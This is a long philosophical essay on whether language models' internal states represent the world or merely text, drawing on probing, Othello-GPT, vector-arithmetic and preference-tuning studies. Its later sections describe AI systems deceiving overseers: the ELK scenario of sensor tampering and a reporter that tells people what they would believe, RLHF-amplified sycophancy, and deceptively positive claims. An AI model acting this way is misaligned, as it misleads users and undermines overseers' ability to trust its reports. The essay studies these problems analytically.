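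Coelho Mollo and Millière take Othello-GPT to show that pre-training can give a model's internal states a function beyond language. The states arose because they helped to predict legal moves, and their accuracy depends on the position in the game. The experiments show that next-token training can produce a state that tracks something not explicit in the tokens, and that the network's predictions depend on that state. The experiments do not settle whether the board counts as part of the world.

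### A model of the board or a bag of rules

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, with accuracies of up to 99 per cent in a test of "unsupervised grounding", and consider this much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than earlier studies provided. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be a peculiarity of one network. But as with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, agreement between models doesn't settle what their shared features represent.

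Nanda and colleagues had already found that the board doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. If the network always computed the board first and derived the legal moves from it, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the thirtieth move on, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and more often towards the end of the game. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. But altering the board state in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with only 0.11 mistakes on average. The network seems to have several ways of reaching an answer and to use the board in at least some of them.

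Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, which suggests that Othello-GPT works out the legal moves from the board position using thousands of separate rules instead of a few general principles. This counts against the claim that the network understands how Othello works. It counts less clearly against the claim that some of its states represent squares, because the rules take the board position as their input. A frog also follows a crude rule when it snaps at small dark things, but few teleosemantic theorists would deny for that reason that its visual states have content.

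Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues that bears more directly on whether a model's states are about text or about the world. Its tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which says that two input sequences lead a machine with a finite number of states to equivalent states exactly when they allow the same continuations. For instance, two routes to the same street corner should leave a traveller with the same choice of onward journeys. If a network allows different continuations after the two routes, it is sensitive to how the text described the journey, not only to where it ended. Vafa and colleagues tested games, logic puzzles and navigation, and found that models that passed existing tests varied in how coherent their internal models were, with negative results for city maps.

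The most favourable results come from artificial data with a known hidden source. Shai and colleagues, whose 2024 study Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss, trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a process moves at random between hidden states and produces visible symbols along the way. The best possible predictor keeps a probability $b(s)$ for each hidden state $s$ and updates it after every symbol $x$:

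$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s b(s)\, T_x(s, s')}{\sum_{s,\,r} b(s)\, T_x(s, r)}$$

Here $T_x(s,s')$ is the probability that the process, when in state $s$, produces $x$ and moves to $s'$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For example, a diary might mention an umbrella on 80 per cent of wet days and 10 per cent of dry days, in a place where each day has a 90 per cent chance of having the same weather as the day before. Before we read today's entry, wet and dry weather are equally likely. If the entry mentions an umbrella, the probability that tomorrow will be wet is 0.365/0.45, or about 0.81, and the probability that tomorrow's entry will mention an umbrella is therefore about 0.67.

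Shai and colleagues found that their networks' activations were arranged as these probabilities predict, even when the possible combinations of probabilities formed a complicated fractal. The activations also carried information about symbols beyond the next one. This is good evidence that training selects states that track hidden causes. But the probabilities depend only on the symbols so far, so a state that matches them can be described both as "how likely it is to be wet" and as "what this diary's entries so far imply about its later ones".

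### From board games to open text

Board games are an unusually favourable case. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a game has a fixed set of objects and explicit rules for which moves are legal, whereas open text has few rigid rules. They therefore restrict their claim about pre-training to limited domains.

Othello-GPT supports the claim that training can select states that track a structure behind the tokens. But it can't show that such states would follow the facts when the facts and the text disagree, because a complete list of moves determines the position exactly, and the board can't differ from what the list implies. For most of Othello-GPT's training there was no board, since a program generated the 20 million games. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that the rules of Othello are essentially a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't.

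Evidence from open text is harder to interpret. Williams discusses a study in which Abdou and colleagues found a modest but statistically significant match between text-trained models' activations for colour words and the similarities people see between colours. This could be because the models represent colours, or because people use words for similar colours in similar ways. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature of the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, in indirect descriptions and in images. When researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions. The response to images makes it less plausible that the feature is only about words, but because the model also processes images, it is weak evidence about training on text alone.

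Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest another way for open text to involve the world. A prompt can contain examples of a task whose success depends on the facts, such as matching the word "cyan" to the numbers that describe the colour on a screen. They propose that the network in effect optimises for that task while it processes the prompt, and so selects activations that suit the task. This is a very loose sense of selection, since the weights don't change, nothing scores the answer, and no activation persists because it led to a success.

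A more promising approach is to look for texts that contain evidence of their mistakes. At a real Othello tournament, a scribe might write down the wrong square for one move. The players continue from the real board, so some later moves may be impossible on the board that the record implies. A network that allowed for the error and tracked the probable real position would predict those moves better than one that assumed the record was correct. If enough training games contained such errors, the loss would favour tracking the facts over the record, though only to the extent that the facts affected what the scribe wrote later. The same could happen with newspapers that correct one another, or with a letter whose date doesn't fit the events it describes. It would not happen with a mistake that nearly every writer shares and nothing else in the text contradicts.

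## How the model's own use of a state bears on its content

A person who puts on glasses that swap left and right at first reaches the wrong way for a cup. Baker and colleagues point out that the person's visual states carry as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's. The states are wrong because the rest of the brain still uses them in the old way and sends the hand left when the cup is on the right.

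On many theories, what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. If so, the training objective at most sets the standard of success. The state's content depends on which of its relations to other things explains how the network meets that standard, and finding that relation requires looking inside the network.

The usual biological example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. Each "place cell" there is most active when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to excite one another. In several models of route planning that Williams describes, the brain runs this network independently of the rat's current position and uses the links between cells to find the shortest way to a goal. The rat arrives quickly if the links match the layout of the maze, and otherwise takes a detour or gets lost.

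### A cheap relation

The links between place cells stand in a structural correspondence to the places. This means that there is a mapping $f$ from internal states to other things under which a relation $R$ among the states mirrors a relation $S$ among the things:

$$R(a,b) \;\text{ if and only if }\; S(f(a), f(b))$$

The relation between internal states can differ in kind from the relation it mirrors. For example, excitation between cells can mirror nearness in a maze, and being further along a direction in activation space can mirror being further north. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, prefers a definition that lets two states map to the same thing, because a system may have more than one way of representing it.

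Structural correspondences are too easy to find for this definition to be a theory of content. The mathematician Max Newman raised this difficulty in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we learn only the structure of the physical world from science. If there are at least as many things as states, we can map each state to a different thing and let $S$ hold between two things whenever $R$ holds between the states mapped to them. The correspondence then holds by construction. Three activations that lie in order along a line correspond in this way to any three things, such as a teapot, the number nine and Norway.

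Even if we exclude invented relations and allow only natural ones, such as distance, two structures can still match by coincidence. Williams imagines that distances in the activation space of a frog's neurons happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's neurons don't represent the asteroids, because the asteroids have nothing to do with how the frog gets food.

For language models, a bigger worry than coincidence is that one correspondence can produce another. If a network's states mirror the way people use colour words, and that use mirrors the colours, then the states mirror the colours too. The network might use only the correspondence with word use, which would make the match with the colours a side effect.

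### Tests of use

Drawing on Shea, Williams divides the question of whether a system exploits a correspondence into two. The first question is whether the system is causally sensitive to the relation among its states, meaning that some process in the system responds to that relation. For example, neurons probably differ slightly in hue, and some mapping may make those differences correspond to something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue. Changing a single state and watching the output is not quite enough to show causal sensitivity, because the relation between states is what is supposed to represent something.

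Mallory identifies a process in transformers that does respond to relations. An attention head compares the states $x_i$ and $x_j$ at two positions in a text by computing

$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices of weights. The result determines how much information moves from one position to the other. Older recurrent networks, which compress the text so far into a single list of numbers, have no such operation, and Mallory concludes that attention makes available content that was only implicit in the relations between states. However, attention compares only positions in the same text. If a prompt mentions Oslo and no other city, nothing in the network compares the state for Oslo with a state for Lima. A map that a researcher assembles from thousands of separate prompts may therefore never operate as a map inside the network.

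Mallory also argues that a network can have several kinds of vehicle at once. Directions in activation space may carry some contents, while the distances that attention computes and the weights may carry others. Some tokens may be only labels, whose relations to one another don't mirror anything. A finding about one kind of vehicle may not hold for the others.

Williams's second question, about success relevance, is whether the system does better at its task when the relations among its states more closely match those among a particular set of things. Training matters because it gives the network its task. If the network has only been pre-trained, that task is to produce probable text.

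Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

A probe can establish the first. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activations, the information they share is at least the uncertainty about $Z$ minus the probe's average loss:

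$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\geq\; H(Z) - L_{\text{probe}}$$

Harding proposes testing for use with an intervention that removes only the information in question from the activations. If performance gets worse, the system was using that information. Nobody knows how the later layers decode it, so Harding requires the intervention to make every successful probe that could plausibly resemble those layers less certain about the property. The intervention must also leave other information in the same activations intact. For example, a model that correctly continues "The man with the children" with "waves" instead of "wave" may be using both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the sentence, and a clumsy attempt to erase one could damage the other.

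The misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain failures. In Harding's example, a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because a state misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb and later layers then process the sentence as though it had two verbs.

Harding stipulates the task instead of deriving it from training, explicitly to avoid the dispute about whether models represent the world. Harding's criteria are useful for finding out which state does what, but they can't settle that dispute, because a researcher who stipulates that the task is to name capital cities has already made success depend on facts about the world.

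Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to success at all. A map of Toronto whose compass rose points the wrong way will reliably get its user lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. Yetman requires only that a state carry information the system can exploit, and that exploiting it enable robust behaviour related to the thing represented. Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion and argues that making representation relative to a task sacrifices too much generality.

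The map example is a good objection to the claim that every use of a representation must succeed. It is a weaker objection to the claim that success has something to do with content, because the map gets its content from the people who drew it, and no one gives a network's state its content in that way. Yetman's account is also deliberately neutral on whether a model's states represent the world or only text, and it is hard to see how to choose between the two without a standard of success.

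### Colours and places

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues found a modest match between colours and activations, an early example of a correspondence between language models and the world. According to Williams, they gave three models trained on text (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They compared the resulting activations with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional system of colour coordinates. Abdou and colleagues call a complete match unlikely, because much besides perception influences how people use colour words. This kind of comparison does not establish causal sensitivity or success relevance.

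Gurnee and Tegmark's work on latitude provides more evidence about relations. To check whether the geography came from their probe rather than the model, they retrained the probe without any places from one country, then tested it on that country. For each place tested, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For the largest model, this error averaged 7.1 per cent when the probe had been trained on other places in the country and 16.4 per cent when it hadn't, compared with 50 per cent for random guesses.

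The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model represents the countries' relative positions and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. Relative positions are what matter for a theory based on structural correspondence. But the result could also come from a hierarchy of simple features, such as "in Asia" or "on the coast", that together place a country roughly where it belongs.

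### Capital cities by addition

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the one for "Italy" gave a result close to the vector for "Rome". Applying the same relation to "Florida" gave "Tallahassee", which is the state's capital but not its largest city. The program that produced these vectors learned only from which words occur near each other. A network's internal geometry can therefore match the facts about capitals even when the network has learned only from word statistics.

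Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that a language model uses vector arithmetic like word2vec's to answer questions. They gave GPT-2 Medium a prompt that stated the capital of France as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. They applied the model's output step to its intermediate states to see which word each state would produce. After layer 18 the word was "Poland". Layer 19 then added a vector to the state, and the word became "Warsaw".

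They then put that vector into a different computation. The new prompt repeated the words "table mug free China", which made "China" a likely next word but had nothing to do with capitals. When the vector replaced the output of part of layers 18 to 23, "Beijing" became the most probable word. Across countries, the right capital rose on average from about tenth place to third, and came first in 21.3 per cent of cases. In about 37 per cent of cases the vector had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations for countries that people seldom write about. Sometimes the result was another city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

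Williams uses this to illustrate causal sensitivity, and speculates that the network may work out the offset between its states for "France" and "Paris" and then move the state for "Poland" by the same amount. If so, a relation between states would have a causal effect. The experiment shows that adding the vector has the right effect in many cases, but not that the network got the vector by comparing two states. It also doesn't settle what the states represent. The same method produced a vector that put words into capital letters, and the capitalised word came first in 53.5 per cent of cases. Since the same mechanism can work for both spelling and geography, it can't show that the states in either case represent anything beyond words.

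Later work made the effect look more general. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), a single country-to-capital vector changed how the model GPT-J continued ordinary sentences. After "A couple years ago I visited Grenada, and I was", the model supplied its capital, St. George's. In another case, the model correctly named Rome as the capital of Italy but wrongly added that Rome was the largest city in the world.

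Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, explain that such arithmetic often fails on a model's raw activations because an activation for "Athens", for example, also contains information about the word's spelling, which interferes with the result. They used the weights of attention heads that copy the meanings of words to pick out part of each activation in Llama-2-7b. Within that part, sums such as "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the raw activations. Using heads that copy exact tokens instead, they picked out a part in which "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gave "dancing".

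These results fit Mallory's view that one network contains several formats. They also show that the regular geometry lies in a part of the activations that some attention heads pass on, so it is less likely to be irrelevant to the computation, as the color of neurons is. But Feucht and colleagues measured the geometry without changing it, so they didn't test whether the model's answers depend on it.

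### Moving a city

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read the coordinates of cities from the activations of two pre-trained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They adjusted GPT-Neo's layer 12 activation for a city step by step to move the probe's reading towards or away from the city's true location. The rest of the network then completed a sentence saying which country the city was in.

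Moving the activations away from the true locations reduced the model's accuracy by about 0.50, nearly to zero. Moving them closer raised it by only 0.0018, though the gain was statistically significant across 100 repetitions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best. That is possible, but the model was wrong about half the time, so it had room to improve. Its errors may have had causes other than inaccurate coordinates.

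In a related test, a separate classifier predicted a city's country from the model's last layer. Adjusting the activation for Tokyo to fit the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China, but its answer remained Japan. The interventions on Othello-GPT had a much clearer effect, changing the model's predictions to match the altered board. One explanation is that the model also has more direct information about which country Tokyo is in, and that coordinates play only a small part in the prediction.

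One of Williams's two criticisms, about counting true answers instead of probable ones, matters less here than it might. People who write about Tokyo nearly always put it in Japan, so the true answer is usually also the probable one.

The lack of a rival arrangement for comparison is a more serious problem. An activation that no longer fits a city's coordinates probably no longer fits the way people write about the city either, and that mismatch could have damaged the model's answers. Random noise left the classifier's accuracy unchanged, which shows that not just any disturbance has this effect but doesn't test a rival account of what the activations represent.

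### Sydney or Canberra

Williams's proposed experiment would vary the fit with the facts and the fit with word statistics separately. For Australia, one change to the geometry of a chosen layer would fit the facts by relating the model's states for Australia and Canberra in the same way as its states for France and Paris. The other would fit the word statistics by relating the state for Australia to the one for Sydney in that way instead.

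If $\Delta S_{\text{world}}$ and $\Delta S_{\text{text}}$ are the resulting changes in the network's success across all the relevant contexts, the hypothesis that it exploits the real relation predicts that at some layer

$$\Delta S_{\text{world}} > \Delta S_{\text{text}}$$

Loosening each fit should have the opposite effect, with more harm from loosening the one that the network exploits.

If a pre-trained network's later layers start from the real capital and adjust for the writer, as with the speaker who is bad at geography, then making the state match the facts better could help the network predict even false text. If the later layers instead pass on whichever city name goes with the country, the second alteration should help more.

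For a network with preference tuning, Williams would measure success by the truth of the answers and could reach a different verdict. The training objective therefore still has a real influence on content, since two networks with the same middle-layer states could differ in what those states represent if their training had made different outputs count as successes.

None of the experiments on colours, coordinates or capitals includes this comparison. It would improve them greatly, but how much it could show depends on how good a rival explanation the researchers choose. Simple co-occurrence is a weak rival. "Sydney" may appear near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, but careful writers put "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is". A network that tracked what writers put in that position would behave almost exactly like one that tracked the capital, so it would also pass the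 test with Canberra. To rule it out, researchers would need cases where most of the text about the capital is wrong, and those are much rarer.

Comparing alterations is also difficult in practice, because two alterations can be the same size by one measure and different sizes by another, and either may result in activations unlike any the network has produced before. A result would be more convincing if it held for several measures of size.

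### When models agree

Huh and colleagues (2024) compared some networks trained on images and others trained on text, and found that their internal geometries agreed more as the models became larger and scored better on benchmarks. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis attributes the similarity between large models to a shared reality.

Text about visible things reflects how they look, so its statistics may mirror the similarities between objects. If they do, a language model that relied only on those statistics would still have a geometry resembling an image model's, even though a network trained only on pictures can't have learned how people use words. The hypothesis that the language model represents objects and the hypothesis that it represents only the statistics of text therefore both predict agreement between images and text, which makes that agreement weaker evidence than it first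 appears.

Landau and Keren cite the correction for chance correlations that Gröger and colleagues made in 2026. Some modest similarities remained after the correction, and Gröger and colleagues attribute these to shared local structure relevant to the models' tasks. They call this an Aristotelian view, in contrast to the Platonic one.

Landau and Keren's objection that agreement doesn't determine content also applies to the surviving similarities. They accept a weaker reading of the hypothesis, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. Showing that the models represent reality would require identifying the vehicles, showing what they do inside each network and explaining how they contribute to its successes and failures. Landau and Keren also doubt that it makes sense to ask what a state represents apart from any task. Baker and colleagues likewise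 argue that similarity analysis can show that two systems hold similar information in a similar format, which each could use, but not that either system actually uses it.

### Relations without labels

Relations inside a single network might still be so distinctive that they fit only one content. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested this idea on small networks that classify handwritten digits, with ten output units, one for each digit. Lässig calculated how similar the incoming weights of each pair of units were, shuffled the units, and tried to work out from the similarities alone which unit stood for which digit.

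The method compares the shuffled table of similarities with a reference table, averaged over five other networks whose units have known labels. It tries all 3,628,800 orderings of the ten units and keeps the best fit. In networks trained with dropout, which switches off some units at random during training, the method matched every unit to the right digit. It matched 38 per cent of units correctly in networks trained without dropout, and close to the 10 per cent expected by chance in untrained networks. The two kinds of trained network classified digits almost equally well, so how well the relations between units identified a digit depended on a detail of training that hardly affected performance on the task.

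With only two units, the method did no better than guessing, because the first is exactly as similar to the second as the second is to the first. Any symmetrical structure has this problem. If a model's states for the months form a perfect circle, turning the circle by one month leaves every distance unchanged, so the distances can't determine which state represents January. Real networks usually have less symmetrical structures, and with all ten digits only one ordering fitted well.

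Lässig concludes that, within the setting of the experiment, the relations completely determine what each unit represents, and argues that the method discovers structure in the network instead of imposing an interpretation on it. The method does discover structure, since the same pattern recurs in separately trained networks, even ones with different numbers of hidden units. But the reference table includes digits only because someone knew the labels of the first five networks. Without those labels, the method could match units across networks but could not show that any of them represented the digit seven. Those labels came from training, which rewarded each unit for responding to images that people had already sorted by digit.

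## Whether reward ties a state to truth, to approval or to human belief

In preference tuning, people can penalise a false answer even when most of the training text contains the same mistake. A judge who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can choose "Canberra" over "Sydney", however many writers have got it wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument for states about the world on this. Its steps are roughly:

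1. Judges prefer accurate answers.
2. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is.
3. So tuning reinforces some internal states because they help the model to give accurate answers, which they do by carrying information about the world.
4. A state that training reinforced because it carries information about something has the function of carrying that information.
5. So some states of a tuned model have functions, and therefore contents, that involve the world.

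The argument doesn't require the model to be right very often. Prey animals raise many false alarms because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator, but their alarm states are still about predators.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, illustrates the third step. Suppose a pre-trained model tends to name a country's best-known city when asked for its capital. Judges choose Canberra over Sydney, Ankara over Istanbul and Ottawa over Toronto. Before tuning, the loss on each pair is about 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, a tenfold increase in the probability of "Canberra" relative to "Sydney" reduces the loss on that pair to about 0.10.

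Suppose the model has one state that tracks how famous a city is and another that tracks whether it is the capital. Relying on fame gives the wrong answer for all three pairs, so the updates reduce the first state's influence on the answer and increase the second's. If the second state later leads the model to call Casablanca the capital of Morocco, that state has failed to do what tuning reinforced it for doing.

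For the third step, Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a post on the Brains Blog that states which help to produce true answers persist through tuning because they carry information that matters to success. But tuning is usually much shorter than pre-training, and its objective penalises drift from the starting model, so a state may persist only because tuning did not change it. The argument requires the stronger claim that tuning would have weakened the state if the state had led to false answers.

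### A small change late in training

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether a model's states have content. Pre-training usually takes most of the time, money and computing power, and it produces most of the abilities that lead people to ask whether those states are meaningful. GPT-3, for example, was only pre-trained, yet it did better than earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks.

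Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that even a brief learning history can begin to establish functions that involve the world. On their account, these functions depend on the process that selected the weights for a task, and they set no minimum on how long that process must last. They also observe that fine-tuning has become more central to what models can do since they first circulated their paper in 2023, which weakens the claim that it is marginal.

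The length of a stage of training is a poor guide to what it determines. Dogs' sense of smell took millions of years to evolve, but a few weeks of treats can make a dog's sitting down a signal for explosives. The dog could already smell explosives, though, and the treats mainly taught it what to do when it did. Similarly, if a pre-trained model already has a state that matches the real capitals, tuning may do little more than connect that state to the answer. Grindrod's objection therefore has some force against the claim that tuning gives the state a content it lacked, but less against the claim that tuning changes what counts as a successful answer.

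### One hundred comparisons

Judges compare an answer with what they believe, perhaps after looking something up, because they can't compare it directly with the world. A state could therefore earn reward by tracking the judges' beliefs instead of the facts, which is a more serious problem for the argument.

Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one. In 10 cases they choose the false answer because they share a misconception, such as the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A state that tracks which answer the judges believe matches all 100 of their choices, while a state that tracks which answer is true matches only 90.

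We can express the difference as a loss. A model that relies only on the truth-tracking state does best if it gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 of winning each comparison. Its average loss is then

$$-0.9 \log 0.9 - 0.1 \log 0.1 \approx 0.325$$

A model that relies on the belief-tracking state can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by becoming more confident, so the updates push it towards relying on that state rather than one that tracks truth.

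If the judges get all 100 comparisons right, a state that tracks the truth and a state that tracks the judges' beliefs both match every label, so they earn the same reward. More careful judging can therefore remove the cases in which the reward favours belief over truth, but it can't create cases that favour truth over belief as long as the judges always choose the answer they believe.

Labelling mistakes favour tracking the judges' beliefs over tracking the truth only if the model can predict the mistakes. If the judges had pressed the wrong button 10 times at random, nothing in the questions would show which labels were wrong, and tracking the judges' beliefs would be no better than tracking the truth. If different judges make different mistakes, the truth may predict the labels better than any one judge's beliefs do, though perhaps no better than the majority opinion.

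The way a network learns might also determine whether a state represents truth or human belief. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, discuss the idea that networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and that a pre-trained model may correct some errors in its feedback because the truth fits the labels more simply. They cite experiments in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some of the weaker models' mistakes. But they expect models to learn mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as preferring answers that agree with the user. Where simplicity does favour truth, the state represents truth rather than belief because of how the network learns, since the labels alone don't determine which it represents.

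*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning shifts what a model represents from co-occurrence statistics towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgments of the model's outputs. The 100 comparisons show why this conclusion is attractive, since a model that repeats a judge's false belief gets the full reward. Natural selection, by contrast, never rewarded frogs for mistaking pellets for prey, because a frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food.

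Someone who thinks the model's states represent the world could reply that a tuned model responds to judges' beliefs only as a means of responding to facts, just as vision, on Neander's theory, responds to light as a means of responding to red things. The comparison works when the judges are right, because the facts then help explain their beliefs. It fails for the 10 mistakes, where the updates reinforced agreement with a belief that no fact supported.

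Even if reward ties a state to human beliefs, the state would still represent something outside language. What people believe about the Great Wall, for example, is a fact about people, and it could differ from what they write. A state that represented those beliefs would be about people rather than the wall.

Cojocariu regards a model's connection to the world as inherited and argues that judges can't make it direct. A judge compares text with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. The frog that represents a fly, by contrast, is itself the animal that eats or goes hungry.

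To illustrate this dependence, Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars whose language model, brought from Earth, keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu expects its associations to change only once new text by the settlers enters its training. But the settlers could also rate its answers. A few of them could rate this advice poorly without writing about the Martian atmosphere, and the model would then change because of a fact missing from its training text. So judges can do more than pass on old text, even if the model depends on them entirely.

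*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that these models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their data and feedback, and that people can easily distort those truths. This is a good reason to doubt a model's reliability, but a weaker reason to deny that its states are about the world. Someone who acquires false beliefs about uranium from an unreliable teacher still has beliefs about uranium.

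*The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and claims that under RLHF "truth carries no gradient", because RLHF rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone. That is too strong if judges are usually right. In the 100 comparisons, relying on the truth-tracking state gives a loss of 0.325, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The updates would therefore push a guessing model towards the truth, though they would push it further towards the judges' beliefs.

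### Translating knowledge or predicting a judge

A well-known problem in AI safety has the same structure. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a sequence of actions. A planning program then picks actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was happening. The prediction model might contain information about the tampering even though the footage did not reveal it.

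To extract this information, engineers could train a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions about what is happening, and reward it for correct answers in situations that people understand. Harris and colleagues summarise the two kinds of reporter that might result: a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents internally, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from the limited evidence.

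When the cameras work and the judges can understand what they show, the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. They disagree when someone tampers with the cameras well enough to fool the judges. The translator then reports the tampering, while the simulator reports that everyone is happy. If the training set included such a case, labelled by the judges, the simulator would earn more reward.

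One proposed solution is to reward a reporter for answers that are hard to predict or that change with the prediction model's internal state. This could favor a translator over a simulated human, because a translator's answers would vary with the hidden facts, while a person who can't tell what happened may give the same uncertain answer every time. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit what a person can see. Its answers would then vary as much as the objective required without conveying what that state represents. When simulating a human is much simpler than translating, this strategy is also simpler than translating.

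The problem of eliciting latent knowledge assumes that the prediction model has states about the world, so it can't establish that there are any. But it does show that rewarding a model for matching human belief doesn't guarantee that its states are about human belief. To predict what a person would conclude from the footage, a human simulator must first work out what the footage will show, and it may do this using states that track the people and the tampering. A language model could likewise start from a state that matches the truth about the Great Wall and then adjust its answer for what judges think. Whether tuning changes what the model's states represent or only how the model uses them therefore depends on what happens inside the network.

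### Agreement with the user

Judges may also reward an answer because it agrees with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's views at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when tuning increases it.

Suppose a user's prompt contains a false belief. Let $p_1$ be the proportion of the starting model's answers that agree with it and $p_0$ the proportion that don't. For the best possible solution to the RLHF objective, the proportion that agree changes by

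$$\frac{p_1\, p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p_1 m_1 + p_0 m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the agreeing answers, $m_0$ is its average over the others, and $r$ is the reward. If 20 per cent of the starting model's answers agree and every agreeing answer gets $\beta$ more reward than every other answer, tuning raises the proportion that agree to about 40 per cent. If the starting model almost never agrees, tuning hardly changes it, because this kind of tuning only reweights answers the model already gives.

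Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took questions from benchmarks of factual knowledge and added pressure from a user, who either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

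They then tested whether these scores predict behaviour. For each prompt, a model wrote several answers and a reward model picked the best. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others.

This is evidence against the first premise of the argument from post-training, at least as a general rule about what gets rewarded. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so the reward isn't simply for agreement. The scores came from reward models, which may add their own errors to those of the human judges.

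Shapira and colleagues consider two explanations of why judges might favour answers that agree with the user. Judges may prefer an answer that feels supportive even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the misconception and choose the answer that seems true to them. The paper cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred even after controlling for truthfulness. The updates favour a state that tracks what the user thinks if judges reward support, but one that tracks what the judges think if they share the user's mistakes.

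One could separate the two by comparing judges who write their own prompts with judges who assess other people's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the first group will produce more sycophantic models, because the judge and the user then share every misconception. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the further possibility that judges who have worked under strain for a long time reward different answers, whether or not those answers agree with anyone's views.

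*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares what a model claims with a measure of what it internally believes. An assistant had information that a feature was present, absent or of unknown status. Before RLHF, it made deceptively positive claims in 11.8 per cent of cases where the feature was absent and 20.9 per cent where its status was unknown. RLHF increased both rates, the second by much more. It also made the model more willing to assert things it gave a low probability. This is consistent with the idea that tuning can change how a model uses its information about the facts without replacing that information.

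An arithmetic experiment by Harris and colleagues shows how a reward for agreement can fail to distinguish honesty from flattery. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one-digit additions with a user's answer and trained it to say whether the answer was correct. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing. The value $s$ stood for the judge's suggestibility and varied between 0.5 and 1.5. When the user was right, the model received at least 1 for agreeing and nothing for disagreeing.

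If the values of $s$ are spread evenly, their average is 1, so a model that can't tell one judge from another gets the same average reward for correcting every wrong answer as for accepting every one. In the experiment, training without information about the judge barely changed the rate of wrongly accepted answers, which was 47.4 per cent before training and 47.9 per cent after.

The researchers' own method, evaluation-conditioned training, adds a description of the judge's suggestibility, $s$, to each prompt. A model that reads the description can earn more reward by correcting mistakes when $s$ is below 1 and agreeing when it is above 1. When prompts after training described a judge who wasn't suggestible at all, a level left out of the training prompts, the average rate fell to 21.6 per cent. Accuracy was 73.8 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for training without descriptions. Training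 with randomly shuffled descriptions gave no such improvement.

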